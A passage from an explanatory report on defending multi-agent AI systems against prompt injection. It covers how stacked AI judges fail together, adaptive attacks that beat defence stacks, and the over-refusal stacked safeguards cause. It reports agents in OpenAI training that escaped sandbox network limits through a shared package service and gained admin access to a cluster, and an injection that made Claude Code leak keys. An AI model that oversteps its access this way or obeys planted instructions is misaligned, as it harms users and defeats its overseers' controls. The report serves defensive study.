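Poor records also make it harder to limit the response. Japan's AI Safety Institute warns that a company unable to determine how far an incident has spread may suspend far more of its systems than necessary. Its guidance for evaluating AI systems therefore includes how well operators can observe and contain them.

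### Who pays when harm crosses company boundaries

Suppose the compromised price-comparison tool leads the buyer's agent to pay $9,000 to a fraudster. The tool's operator, the buyer and the model's developer can each plausibly blame the others, because the operator failed to secure the tool, the buyer let its agent act on the tool's output, and the developer sold a model that followed the planted instruction.

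Reid and colleagues identify three reasons why responsibility may remain unclear. The records may be incomplete, or they may be complete but investigators can't identify the decisive step. There may also have been no decisive step because many individually reasonable actions combined to cause the harm, a problem that better records can't solve.

Companies in a shared environment can agree to sign records of what their agents do. A signature commits the company to one account of events, though it does not prove that the account is accurate. The agreement can also settle in advance who will bear which losses. A victim without such an agreement has to rely on general law, and Reid and colleagues note that lawyers and regulators have yet to work out how agents fit under many existing rules.

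The EU's revised Product Liability Directive resolves part of this uncertainty. It treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. People can claim compensation from the manufacturer of a defective product even if an outsider's actions contributed to the damage. But only individuals can claim, so the directive would not help a company that had paid a fraudster.

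### Can rules stop an attack?

An injection can pass through a team of agents in seconds, while an audit or a legal dispute may take months. Rules can therefore affect an attack in progress only if they have led companies to install software controls beforehand, such as a spending limit or a delay before payment.

Mandatory testing may also miss important interactions between agents. "A collection of safe agents does not make a safe collection of agents," as Tiberio Caetano, who co-wrote the Gradient study, put it on the website of Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Testing a whole team takes a lot of work because the number of possible situations grows rapidly with the number of agents. The same starting conditions can also produce different outcomes, so testers have to repeat each run many times.

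A company can test its agent with other companies' agents only if those companies cooperate. If they don't, it can build imitations of the agents it expects to meet, but the results are only as good as its guesses. The results also go out of date. Reid and colleagues give the example of a booking agent that passes its tests on a marketplace with a handful of other agents and faces dozens six months later. Risk assessors often refuse to approve an agent whose possible actions they can't list, so many agents never get past the trial stage.

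Better security at organisations that follow the law would slow a spreading injection, even though attackers will ignore all these rules and careless strangers may too. The injection needs other people's agents to carry it, and many of those agents will belong to law-abiding organisations.

Without legal duties, companies adopt the other layers unevenly. Authorisation is optional in MCP, signatures are optional in A2A, and the users in the AgentWorm study had left OpenClaw's protective controls switched off. Much of the harm from a hijacked agent may fall on other companies, which gives its owner less reason to pay for protection. Reid and colleagues argue similarly that when agents draw on a shared resource, those that hold back lose out to the rest, so voluntary restraint fails unless rules bind everyone.

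The costs of complying with compulsory standards weigh more heavily on smaller firms, and a standard based on one architecture favours companies whose products already match it, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026). Only ACT, an association of app developers, raised the issue directly in response to NIST's January request. The concern is reasonable. A law requiring every agent to run CaMeL, for instance, would prevent agents from completing many legitimate tasks.

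Rules could require companies to keep usable logs, report attacks, and recheck an agent's authority before it commits money, whatever the system's architecture. These duties seem a better starting point than a rule that simply requires several defences. That rule would be easy to check, but it would add little protection if the same planted text could get past all of them.

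## Whether stacked defences fail independently

The usual argument for requiring several defences is that their miss rates multiply. Every defence misses some attacks, but an attack does harm only if all of them miss it. If the misses are independent, the share of attacks that gets through the whole stack, called the joint miss rate, is the product of the separate miss rates. Two defences that each miss one attack in ten would then together miss one in a hundred.

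Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give an extreme example for AI safety techniques in general. If ten layers each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases, far less often than a single layer that fails 1% of the time. But if the ten layers always fail under the same conditions, the stack fails 10% of the time, ten times as often as the single layer.

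Few people dispute that every defence misses some attacks, and an attack must get past every layer that is in its path. The case for stacking defences also assumes that their misses are unrelated, which is doubtful. Designers usually infer independence from differences in how two defences work, without running both on the same cases and counting how often they fail together.

### Rules and AI judges on 1,119 actions

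Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, did that count for checks on an agent's actions. The test starts with an agent that has already been deceived and measures whether a check would stop what it tries to do next. It uses 1,119 written examples of actions, 560 of which a check should block.

One layer was a set of 174 rules, each of which checked the text of the action for a pattern. The other four layers were AI judges, chat models that read the action and gave a verdict. Any layer could also refer an action to a person. The figures below count a referral as a catch unless otherwise noted.

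The rules missed 75 of the 560 dangerous actions (13.4%), and a judge running on Claude Opus missed 59 (10.5%). If their misses were independent, about eight actions (1.4%) would have got past both, and seven (1.3%) did. A second judge, running on Claude Haiku, also missed 59. If the two judges' misses were independent, about six actions (1.1%) would have got past both, but 29 (5.2%) did.

The overlap is easier to see among the 59 actions that got past the Opus judge. The rules missed 12% of these, about the same as their overall rate, but the Haiku judge missed 49%.

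For two layers with miss rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the exact relation, which Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) use in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, is:

joint miss rate = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *ρ* is the correlation between the two layers' misses. When it is zero, the probability that both layers miss is the product of their individual miss rates. Yang's counts give a correlation of about 0.43 for the two judges and −0.02 for the rules and the Opus judge.

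### How many layers a pair is worth

Yang converts joint miss rates into a number of "multiplication-equivalent" layers:

equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) ÷ ln(*g*)

In this formula, *g* is the geometric mean of the layers' individual miss rates, which for two layers is the square root of their product. The result is the number of independent layers, each missing a share *g* of attacks, that would produce the observed joint miss rate.

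| Pair | Joint miss rate | *g* | Calculation | Equivalent layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and Opus judge | 7/560 = 1.25% | 11.9% | −4.38 ÷ −2.13 | 2.06 |
| Haiku and Opus judges | 29/560 = 5.18% | 10.5% | −2.96 ÷ −2.25 | 1.32 |

Two layers that fail independently score 2. Two layers with equal miss rates that always fail together score 1, and the minimum is slightly higher when the rates differ (1.06 for the rules and the Opus judge). A score above 2 means the misses overlapped less than expected by chance, but with only seven joint misses, the excess is probably noise. The 95% interval is 1.72 to 2.48 for the rules and the Opus judge, and 1.16 to 1.49 for the two judges.

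The other pairs show the same split. Any two of the four judges together were equivalent to between 1.21 and 1.57 layers, while the rules combined with any one judge were equivalent to between 1.80 and 2.13.

Yang requested Claude Opus 5 as the Opus judge, but Opus 4.8 answered 50 of the 112 batches, mostly with no notice except in the log. When Yang repeated the test with fixed model versions, the individual miss rates changed considerably, but the gap between the two kinds of pair did not.

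There are better reasons to doubt that rules and judges are as independent as the 2.06 indicates. Yang also developed the rule set, tuned it on one of the three collections of examples, and patched it after it failed on some cases in another. On the third collection, about cloud services and software infrastructure, the rules missed 46 of 87 dangerous actions. A layer that fails half the time still lets through half of what a judge misses, even if their misses are completely unrelated.

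Yang also tested the layers on 558 risky code snippets from another team. Every layer missed most of them, and the rules paired with a judge scored about midway between complete overlap and independence. A statistical test designed to confirm independence did not do so on the original collections, and Yang concludes that "independence was not established". The evidence that judges fail together is much stronger than the evidence that rules and judges fail independently.

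### Why a more accurate layer may add nothing

Suppose a judge misses 10 attacks out of 100. A second judge that misses the same 10 adds no protection, even though it catches 90% of attacks on its own. A crude word list that catches only 30 attacks, including 5 of those 10, would halve the number of attacks that get through.

Yang saw a similar result after adding a pack of rules about cloud services. The pack reduced the rule set's misses from 75 to 56. But whichever three judges Yang chose, the extended rules caught no more of the actions that all three had missed than the original rules did. The judges were already catching the actions that the new rules caught.

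A company that tested the rule set alone would have considered the pack a clear success, and it would have been one for an agent with no judge. The pack also made the rules look less independent of the judges, because the rules now caught attacks that only they had missed but still missed the attacks that the judges missed too.

Yang also tested a cruder layer, a list of 50 patterns that missed 85.7% of dangerous actions. It still caught two or three of the actions that each group of three judges had failed to stop, counting referrals to a person as misses, which is a small contribution but larger than the cloud pack's. Dung and Mai similarly conclude that a technique that fails in unusual conditions can deserve research priority over a more reliable one that fails when the other techniques do.

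### Referrals to a person

Whether a referral counts as a catch can change which layer looks best. The judge running on GPT-5.5 referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a person, far more than any other layer. If referrals count as catches, it missed 1.4% of the dangerous actions and was easily the most accurate judge, but counting them as misses raises its miss rate to 9.8%, which is ordinary among the judges.

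The choice also affects how much a fourth judge seems to add. The three Claude judges together missed 26 actions, and the GPT-5.5 judge appeared to catch 21 of them. Eight of those 21 were referrals, so without anyone to review them, the fourth judge would have stopped only 13.

Yang found that five conclusions depended on whether referrals counted as catches or misses. In each case, counting them as catches favoured the judge that referred more actions. The main comparison held either way. When referrals counted as misses, 35 actions got past both the Haiku and Opus judges instead of 29, but the pair was still worth 1.32 layers, compared with 2.09 for the rules and the Opus judge.

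The right count depends on what the reviewer does, which Yang did not measure. A careful reviewer would catch most of the referred attacks, but one who approves everything, as people may come to do after thousands of harmless requests, would miss them all. A company with no reviewer should use the stricter count.

### Hard cases or shared weaknesses

Two judges may fail together because they share a weakness, perhaps from similar training data, or because some cases are hard for almost any judge. Reliability engineers have known since the 1980s that variation in difficulty is enough to make separately built programs fail together.

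Suppose one attack in five is hard. Two judges each miss half of the hard attacks, independently of each other, and none of the easy ones, so each misses 10% of all attacks. A quarter of the hard attacks get past both judges, which is 5% of all attacks rather than the 1% predicted by multiplying their miss rates. The pair is equivalent to 1.3 independent layers, almost exactly what Yang measured, yet the example assumes no weakness specific to these two judges.

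Yang tried to separate the explanations by scoring each case's difficulty according to how many of the other layers missed it. Difficulty accounted for 31.8% to 61.8% of the judges' excess joint misses, depending on which layers supplied the score and how referrals were counted. The remainder does not prove a shared weakness, because the score measures difficulty only roughly. The score could also count a shared weakness as difficulty, since cases that exploit a weakness in every judge will look hard.

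At a given level of difficulty, both judges in a pair missed the same command less often when it was disguised, by encoding or similar means, than when it was not. Disguises had seemed likely to be a shared weakness, and this is only weak evidence against that, because very few joint misses involved a disguise.

The cause of shared failures matters when choosing a second judge. A different supplier's model might not share a weakness that comes from training, but it would probably still struggle with cases that are hard for every model. So far, changing supplier has helped little. Yang tested a judge from DeepSeek. Its pairs with the other judges were worth 1.31 to 1.43 layers, compared with 1.21 to 1.32 for pairs of Claude judges. Most of that advantage disappeared when referrals were counted as misses.

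*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found a similar limit on a task unrelated to security. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, and the majority decided. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all be wrong on fewer than one item on average. The panel carried about as much information as 2.2 independent judges, by a measure that differs from Yang's in counting votes rather than layers. Five judges were already equivalent to nearly 2 independent ones, and the average correlation between judges implies a ceiling of about 2.6, however many more are added.

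Some injections work on one model but not on others. Dziemian and colleagues released 95 injections from Gray Swan's public competition that had worked on the Qwen model but on none of the closed models. They selected injections that did not transfer, so the number does not show how often models differ in this way.

### When the attacker adapts

Yang's study tested the defences on fixed examples, and no attacker rewrote an action after seeing which layer had stopped it. An attacker who knew the rules could look for a harmful action that matched none of them, then adjust it until the judge also let it through. The score of 2.06 describes how misses overlapped in the fixed examples, not protection against someone searching for the overlap.

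In an August 2026 study, Alotaibi and Ahmed tested defences against attackers who knew them, but the attacks were jailbreaks rather than prompt injections. They placed seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small, old open model. These included filters for unusual text, detectors reading the model's internal activity, a system prompt encouraging refusal, and a separate guard model that classified requests and answers. An automated attacker tried to get answers to 100 harmful requests, first against each safeguard alone and then against all seven together.

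Without any safeguard, the attack succeeded 74% of the time. The guard model cut this to 3%, but five of the other six safeguards made no measurable difference. With the guard model in the stack, too few attacks succeeded to show how the other six combined, so the researchers removed it.

| Six safeguards without the guard model | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Best single safeguard | 65% |
| Predicted from the separate attacks | 47% |
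| Measured on the combined stack | 57% |

The 47% is the share of requests on which the attacker beat every safeguard on its own, so it already accounts for overlap between them. Multiplying the six success rates gives about 14%. That is far too low, partly because each rate reflects the model's own refusals, and multiplying counts those refusals six times, as if they were separate protections.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between 47% and 57% to interactions among the safeguards. Chance in the attacker's search probably also contributes. Suppose the safeguards are useless, so an attack on one request works 80% of the time whichever one is present. The attack would succeed in all six separate tests only 26% of the time (0.8⁶), but it would get past the combined stack about 80% of the time.

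The experiment also supports the view that differences in difficulty between requests explain much of the overlap in failures. Two runs of the attack against the unprotected model tended to succeed on the same requests, with a correlation of 0.62. No pair of safeguards had a measurably higher correlation, so their joint failures could come mostly from requests that the model answers easily. On a second model, Llama-2-7b, difficulty explained much less of the overlap.

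The guard model's 3% failure rate depended on the attacker. A second automated attacker, which rewrote its requests after reading the model's replies, got past the guard 19% of the time with about a thirtieth as many attempts. A designer who had tested only the first attacker would have greatly overestimated the stack's best layer.

In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) tested a set of jailbreak filters. The filters blocked every attempt using the strongest ordinary attack tested, but an attack aimed at the whole set got through 71% of the time.

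Evidence on prompt injection is similar. *DefenseComposer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) combined 13 defences in 66 configurations around an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Against three of the stacks, fixed attacks succeeded at most 0.4% of the time, but attacks tailored to each complete stack succeeded in 8% to 11% of 100 runs. The same tailored attacks succeeded in 14% to 44% of runs without defences, so the stacks still helped, but much less than the fixed test suggested. Tailored attacks succeeded 8% of the time against both a stack of two defences and a stack of four.

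### How false alarms accumulate

An attack has to get past every layer, but a single layer is enough to block legitimate work. If layers wrongly stop shares *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on of harmless requests, and these errors are unrelated, the whole stack stops:

1 − (1 − *f*₁)(1 − *f*₂)(1 − *f*₃)…

If four layers each stop 5% of harmless requests and their errors are independent, together they would stop about 19%. If all four made the same mistakes, the total would stay at 5%. A layer that fails differently from the others therefore adds more protection than one that overlaps with them, but it is also more likely to interrupt work that the others would allow.

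Alotaibi and Ahmed tested whether stacked safeguards fail independently, using 100 harmless requests. The model refused 8 by itself. With one safeguard added, between 8 and 39 went unanswered, including those 8. Across these single-safeguard tests, 60 different requests were refused at least once. The full stack of seven refused 83, slightly more than the 81 expected if the safeguards erred independently.

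The extra 23 were requests that no safeguard had refused on its own. Some safeguards change the model's instructions or input instead of just allowing or blocking a request, and those changes can trigger a refusal later. The stack refused all but two of a separate set of 400 harmless requests.

Interactions between defences can also stop agents from completing harmless tasks. In Chen and colleagues' tests, an undefended agent completed 80% of harmless tasks, and one particular stack of four defences reduced this to 5%, or two tasks out of 40. The researchers compared the logs of the 38 failures with runs that used fewer defences. They attributed 30 failures to interactions between defences and 6 to a single defence, and the cause of the other 2 was unclear.

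In one of their examples of such a failure, from another stack, a user asked an agent to post an exact sentence to a chat channel. One defence paraphrased the text that the agent read, to break up any hidden instructions, so the agent posted the paraphrase. A second defence, which checked whether actions matched the user's request, had also received the paraphrase and did not flag the post. Giving both the agent and the checker the original request solved the problem.

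With the four defences stacked, recording where cleaned text had come from raised task completion from 5% to 35%, and the fixed attacks still failed. Much of the lost task completion was therefore avoidable, but a company would have discovered the loss only by testing the defences together.

### Two learned filters in two layers

A company that screens web pages with one classifier and messages between agents with another may draw them as separate layers of its system. If each misses 10% of attacks and the misses are unrelated, 1% will get past both. If the pair is only as effective as 1.3 independent layers, like Yang's two judges, 5% will get past both (0.1¹·³). The second classifier still halves the number of successful attacks, which may justify its cost, but five times as many will succeed as the company had planned for.

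The comparison with Yang's judges could be too pessimistic. Those judges all receive the same text, whereas a classifier for incoming pages and one for outgoing commands receive different inputs. Anthropic relies on this difference when it combines its probes with a classifier for tool calls.

Chen and colleagues provide some support for placing defences at different points. Fixed attacks succeeded 1.7% of the time on average against pairs that combined a defence acting on text with one controlling tool use, and 7.1% against pairs that acted only on text. Some of the controls on tool use also relied on a language model's judgement, but those controls could stop a harmful call outright, so the mixed pairs' lower rate does not necessarily mean that their errors were less related. The averages also come from fixed attacks, which made some of the researchers' stacks look far stronger than they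 were.

Layers that fail together may still reduce the damage. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), every individual defence that relied on the model eventually allowed a leak rated at least 0.9 for severity. A combination of them still leaked, but the worst leak in 5,000 attacks was rated only 0.10. An output filter that did not rely on the model stopped every leak in 15,000 attacks by itself.

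A team of agents might have a screening model on each agent's input, a classifier at the shared gateway and a supervising model that approves actions. All three layers rely on learned judgement. Yang's three Claude judges together were equivalent to about 1.5 layers. Until somebody has tested the team's stack against attackers who know how it works, 1.5 is a safer starting estimate than three.

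## How to combine the layers

Several checks that all judge text may protect little better than one, so a designer gains more by adding a defence that acts at a different step of the attack. An injected instruction has to enter a model's context, change what the model does and get past the limits on the agent's tools. In a multi-agent system, it may also pass through several other agents before it does harm. No single layer can observe and change all of these steps.

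### Why no single layer is enough

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) concludes that no defence at a single layer is sufficient. A stronger argument for combining layers is that each would leave gaps even if it worked perfectly, whereas the survey's conclusion could reflect only the flaws in today's defences.

Even if a model never followed an injected instruction, an outsider could still insert a tool call by altering the model's reply in transit, and a dishonest supplier could still trigger a payment by falsely claiming that an invoice is overdue.

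The other layers have similar limits. Perfect permission checks would still let a hijacked agent misuse the tools its task requires, perfect signatures would still verify its messages as unaltered, and a perfect law would act too slowly to stop an attack in progress. In most of these cases, a different layer can act at the step that the first one misses.

| Failure | Layer that can stop it | What remains |
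|---|---|---|
| A model obeys planted text | Agent: software blocks calls the task does not need | Misuse of calls the task does need |
| Planted text asks only for permitted actions | Model: the model ignores the text | A small failure rate, which an attacker can exploit by trying repeatedly |
| Someone alters a model's reply in transit | Platform: the agent checks the provider's signature | Replies that were already wrong when the provider signed them |
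| One agent's findings become another's orders | Platform: data travels in a separate channel | Untrusted data can still choose between planned branches |
| Planted text waits in a memory file | Platform: software loads stored text as data, with its provenance | Emails and payments that have already gone out |
| A hijacked agent gives a false answer | Platform: the system compares several agents' answers | Agents that all read the same poisoned page |
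| Another company's agent passes on planted text | Governance: a contract requires joint tests and access to logs | Strangers who have signed no contract |

This is a good argument against relying on one layer, but it doesn't prove that every system needs all four or that four will close every gap. The survey sorts attacks by seven parts of an agent system and four timescales, and seven of the 28 combinations have no defence, not even a claimed one. Yang and colleagues warn that "local protection does not imply path closure", because an attack that fails at one step may reach the same result by another route.

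Researchers also disagree about how much a design should rely on the model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) argues that engineers should treat the model as untrusted, much as an operating system treats a program, and enforce security outside it. The paper analyses eleven attacks on products such as ChatGPT and Claude Code. By its classification, all eleven sent information somewhere it should not have gone, and in six the agent had more power than its task needed. In one case, Claude Code required user approval for many commands that could send data out, but let one such command run without it. An instruction hidden in a code file made the agent leak secret keys with that command.

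Enforcement outside the model works well against harms that a rule can describe, such as sending keys to an unknown server. It helps much less against harm done through permitted actions, such as booking the attacker's hotel, where most of the protection comes from the model's own resistance to injection. A sensible design uses fixed rules to block the outcomes its owner could not tolerate and relies on the model's resistance for the rest.

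### Four defences, tested singly and together

Paul and Nandy measured how far defences stop attacks that other defences miss. They built a six-agent system that analyses financial documents. An orchestrator divides the work among a retrieval agent that reads company filings, a code agent that runs calculations, an analysis agent, a compliance agent that checks results against regulations, and an output agent.

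They attacked this team by 14 routes, with 50 attempts on each. The routes fall into four categories: the user's own input, the output of tools, messages between agents, and manipulation of the orchestrator, for instance to make it send work to the wrong agent. An attempt succeeded if an agent acted outside its permitted scope. The system prompts already told the agents to refuse such requests, and Paul and Nandy then added four defences:

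- Software signs each message and records which agents contributed to it.
- A sanitiser at every agent's boundary checks the format and length of messages and uses a classifier to look for instructions.
- A gateway gives each agent only the tools for its role.
- An anomaly detector compares the traffic with a map of expected connections.

The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded. The last column is the average over all 14 routes, calculated from the category results.

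| Defence | User input (3 routes) | Tool output (4) | Between agents (4) | Orchestrator (3) | All routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompts only | 19 | 43 | 31 | 28 | 31.2 |
| Signing and provenance | 19 | 43 | 2.8 | 18 | 21.0 |
| Sanitising | 8.4 | 9.5 | 31 | 22 | 18.1 |
| Tools limited by role | 19 | 34 | 31 | 16 | 26.1 |
| Anomaly detection | 14 | 38 | 24 | 4.5 | 21.7 |
| All four | 3.8 | 4.6 | 1.2 | 3.4 | 3.2 |

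No single defence made a large difference in all four categories. Signing nearly ended attacks between agents but did nothing about poisoned tool output, while sanitising did the reverse. Only the anomaly detector reduced all four rates, and three of those reductions were modest. Together, the defences brought every rate below 5%.

The paper gives the combined success rate as 4.2%, but its category results average 3.2%. The same weighting reproduces the reported 31.2% for system prompts alone. Paul and Nandy may have used only the first two categories, because the plain average of those is 4.2% and they describe the remaining successes as coming from them. The combined rates also don't correspond to whole numbers of attacks (1.2% of 200 attempts, for example, is 2.4). These discrepancies make the decimals hard to trust, but they don't change the main result.

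If each defence stopped the same share of attacks in the stack as it did alone, we could predict the combined rate by multiplication. For attacks on the orchestrator:

28% × (18/28) × (22/28) × (16/28) × (4.5/28) = 1.3%

| Category | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| User input | 6.2% | 3.8% |
| Tool output | 6.6% | 4.6% |
| Between agents | 2.2% | 1.2% |
| Orchestrator | 1.3% | 3.4% |

The stack did better than predicted in three categories and worse for the orchestrator. Anomaly detection alone reduced the orchestrator's rate to 4.5%. Adding the other three defences only lowered it to 3.4%, although each stopped between 21% and 43% of these attacks by itself. They probably caught mostly the same attacks as the detector. But every gap between prediction and measurement amounts to about four attacks or fewer, so chance could explain much of the difference.

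Oddly, sanitising had no effect on attacks between agents, even though the sanitiser checked every message and limited its length specifically to stop one of those attacks. Paul and Nandy don't explain this.

The attacks were also easier to stop than a determined attacker's would be, because Paul and Nandy refined them against the system prompts but not against the four defences. The models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B) date from 2024, and each route's figure is the highest rate among the three. The study supports the conclusion that different defences cover different routes more strongly than it supports the estimate that about 3% of attacks would get through a similar stack today.

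### One poisoned document

Suppose an analyst asks this team to check whether a company's annual filing meets disclosure rules and to write a short report for a client. Someone has planted an instruction in the filing to approve it and send the client's records to an outside address.

The retrieval agent reads the filing. If its model ignores the injected instruction, the attack ends there. Suppose the model follows the instruction, and the classifier that screens its output doesn't catch it. The retrieval agent has no email tool, so it can't send the records, but it copies the instruction into its extract for the orchestrator.

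At this point the platform should preserve a label showing that the extract came from an outside document, so that the next agent's software can keep the extract out of that agent's instructions. Suppose the label is lost when the orchestrator summarises the extract. The compliance agent then receives what looks like the orchestrator's request to approve the filing, and approves it. The request's valid signature proves only who sent it, and the anomaly detector raises no alarm because the request took its usual route.

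The output agent now receives the approval along with the demand for the client's records. A rule allowing it to email only the analyst would stop the theft. If that rule is too loose, the agent sends the records outside the company.

Only the governance layer is left. If company policy requires a person to compare each approval with the filing, the reviewer may notice the false approval before the report reaches the client. If the reviewer also misses it, the company needs logs to work out what happened, withdraw the report, and warn others who use the same filing.

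The theft required an unusual action, so limits on tools could block it at several points. The false approval required only the compliance agent's normal work, so the software was unlikely to stop it once the label was gone. A designer should therefore trace each possible harm separately. The missing label also weakened several defences at once, because without it the text could pass as an order, the monitor could not see where the text came from, and the later investigation would have been harder.

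### An order of work

A company rarely has the money or staff to build every layer at once, so it makes sense to start with measures that work regardless of what the text an agent reads says, and with those that later measures depend on.

The first step is to restrict each agent's authority. An agent can't misuse a tool it doesn't have, whether because of an attack nobody has thought of or an ordinary mistake. In the worst case, according to David C, an injection gives the attacker direct access to the agent's tools. A designer can therefore list what an attacker could do with each agent's tools and remove whatever the task doesn't need. David C also passes on a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An agent that had read a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger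 was allowed to do.

These restrictions also combine predictably. As *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out, narrowing the set of permitted actions never allows an action that the old rules forbade, provided the software enforces the rules correctly. Filters that rewrite text lack this guarantee, because one filter's output may cause errors in the next.

The restrictions also have to cover shared services. During internal training and evaluation at OpenAI, with some model-level safeguards turned off, agents ran in separate sandboxes that restricted direct connections. The agents communicated and got around the network limits through a shared service for downloading software packages, which could make outside requests on their behalf. They compromised systems at the AI company Hugging Face and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster, without an outside attacker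 directing them.

Paul and Nandy's tool limits stopped every observed attempt to use a tool outside an agent's role, and some of the worst damage is likely to come from such attempts. The limits rank last among the defences by overall success rate, since 26.1% of injection attempts still succeeded, but that rate counts a distorted summary and a stolen database equally.

The second step is to preserve provenance at handovers, because software can't reliably reconstruct it later and the remaining steps all use it. But when software combines the labels of everything a model reads, as FIDES does, nearly everything may count as untrusted after a few steps. This is called label explosion. Multi-CaMeL limits it by using a separate data channel to keep untrusted values out of the planning model's context. With this approach, Peters-Gill and colleagues had to document the format of every tool's output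 before their protected teams could complete a reasonable share of tasks, though they consider this a modest, one-time job for a given set of tools.

Learned filters can then cover what the first two steps leave open, mainly harmful uses of permitted actions. Adding filters first is riskier, even though they require few changes to the system and sanitising was the best single defence in Paul and Nandy's test. A miss does more damage when nothing else limits what the agent can do, and a second filter may miss the same attacks. A resistant model comes with the choice of supplier, so a company should have one from the start.

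Monitoring comes fourth. David C expects attackers to need several tries to refine an attack, so failed tool calls may give early warning. Limits on authority create these warnings. An agent that may email anyone will succeed the first time it tries to email an attacker, whereas a restricted agent will produce an error that someone can investigate.

The company also has to prepare for recovery before launch by deciding who can cancel credentials, which files to restore, and how to find everything derived from a poisoned document. Staff can rehearse by putting a harmless marked passage in a test document and checking whether they can trace every note, message and file that came from it.

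Last, each control needs an owner with the power to operate it and to stop the agents. Assigning owners may reveal that nobody in the company can operate some of the planned controls, especially where another organisation runs some of the agents, as Reid and colleagues stress. The company should then return to the first step and give its own agents less authority.

### Five questions for a design

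Completing these steps does not guarantee that the defences fit together. Yang and colleagues compare defences by five properties, which work well as questions about a whole design. Paul and Nandy's stack is more thorough than most, but these questions still reveal gaps in it.

- **Path: which harm must the design prevent, and by what routes could an attack cause it?** The 14 routes cover user input, tools, messages and the orchestrator. None involves a memory file that outlasts the session.
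- **Observation: what can each defence observe?** The anomaly detector reads messages between agents. It would miss an agent writing to a file that another agent loads later.
- **Intervention: what can each defence change, and will it act in time?** The detector runs alongside the agents and can only read their messages. Paul and Nandy report that it catches attacks before they spread, but don't describe what holds back a suspicious message.
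- **Trust: what must the attacker be unable to corrupt?** The stack depends on the signing keys, the gateway's rules, the provenance records and the map of expected connections.
- **Recovery: what happens after a successful attack?** Receiving agents quarantine unsigned messages, but nothing in the design finds or repairs the effects of an attack that got through.

Given these answers, a company could claim only that the stack provides some protection against injections that travel through messages within one session. Before using the design for agents with shared memory, the company would need to add provenance labels on stored files, a gateway that can hold a flagged message until someone decides what to do with it, and a way to trace and repair affected files.

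### What the layers cost

The evidence suggests that adding layers costs money, complicates the system and makes managers overconfident, at least when the combination is badly chosen.

In Paul and Nandy's design, reviewing false alarms would take far more time than signing and sanitising messages. Signing takes 3 milliseconds per message and sanitising takes 12, which adds 225 milliseconds (4.7%) to a task with 15 messages. For a company running 1,000 such tasks a day, the delays would add up to less than four minutes. The classifier wrongly flags 2.3% of harmless content. If that rate applies to every message, the company would get about 345 false alarms a day (15,000 × 2.3%), and reviewing them at two minutes each would take over eleven hours of staff time. Blocking flagged messages automatically would save that time but could break legitimate tasks. Paul and Nandy did not report how many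 tasks their agents still completed.

Chen and colleagues tested combinations of defences on single agents. One combination marked untrusted text and removed tools the task did not need. With these two defences, the agent completed 77.5% of harmless tasks, almost as many as without defences, and used 40% fewer tokens. With a stack of four defences, it completed only 5% of harmless tasks and resisted tailored attacks no better than with the two.

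All four defences in the larger stack mark, clean or judge text, so they belong largely to the model layer. The smaller stack combines a model-layer defence with an agent-layer limit. This fits the case for spreading defences across layers instead of putting them all in one. But it is only one comparison, and the researchers chose to study the larger stack closely because it worked so badly. On two other models, Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the smaller stack reduced task completion by 15 percentage points instead of 2.5.

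Combining defences can cause failures that are hard to predict from each defence alone. In one task, an agent had to copy the title "Help me" from one file to another. One defence added markers to the title, which made it long enough for a second defence, which deletes planted instructions, to examine. The second defence mistook "Help" for such an instruction and deleted it. When the defence that deletes instructions ran first, it skipped the short title, and the agent copied it correctly.

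Many such faults can be repaired. Chen and colleagues wrote eleven rules, such as never altering file identifiers, based mainly on the failures they had studied. They gave the rules to an AI coding agent, which used them to repair six pairs of defences that the researchers had not drawn on when writing the rules. In a test of just eight tasks, the completion rate for harmless tasks rose from 67% to 100%, compared with 85% when the agent had only the source code.

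To avoid false confidence, Chen and colleagues recommend comparing the full stack with versions that have fewer defences, then attacking the full stack with knowledge of its defences and their order. If removing a defence changes neither test's result, the company can probably do without it.

Protection can also vary across the system. Yang and colleagues describe MESA, a method that ranks the connections between agents by their importance to security. A company could reserve expensive measures for connections that lead to money or private data. For example, Wang, Chen and Gong propose having several agents answer the same question, which may be worthwhile before a large payment but wasteful for every subtask. There is still little evidence on whether such rankings remain accurate when the task or the attacker changes.

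### When not to connect agents

Removing a connection usually takes less work than guarding it. Six agents that can all message one another have 30 one-way channels (6 × 5). If one agent is the orchestrator and the other five communicate only with it, there are 10. But this makes the orchestrator a more valuable target, and Paul and Nandy's table already lists it as a target in nine of the 14 routes.

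Some tasks don't need agents. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance written with agencies in other countries, suggests considering lower-risk ways to handle repetitive work, including dropping low-value processes. The job applicant task would suit an ordinary program that fetches the records, has a model without tools summarise them, and sends the summary to Julie on Slack. Because the program fixes the recipient, a planted instruction could spoil the summary but not send it to anyone else. The company would lose some flexibility, since a slightly different request would require changing the program.

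Even where agents are worth using, some should not be connected to each other. An agent that reads strangers' messages should not pass free text to one that can move money or open private records, unless software keeps that text out of the second agent's instructions. A company should also avoid connecting its agents to another company's if a hijacked agent on the other side could cause a loss the company couldn't bear, because it may have no way to inspect or repair the other system. In both cases, an agent can prepare a draft and a person can carry out the final step.

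The Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to introduce agents gradually and limit them to low-risk tasks. For a team of agents, this could mean adding one connection at a time and repeating the tests after each one, so that staff can identify and remove a connection that causes a new failure.
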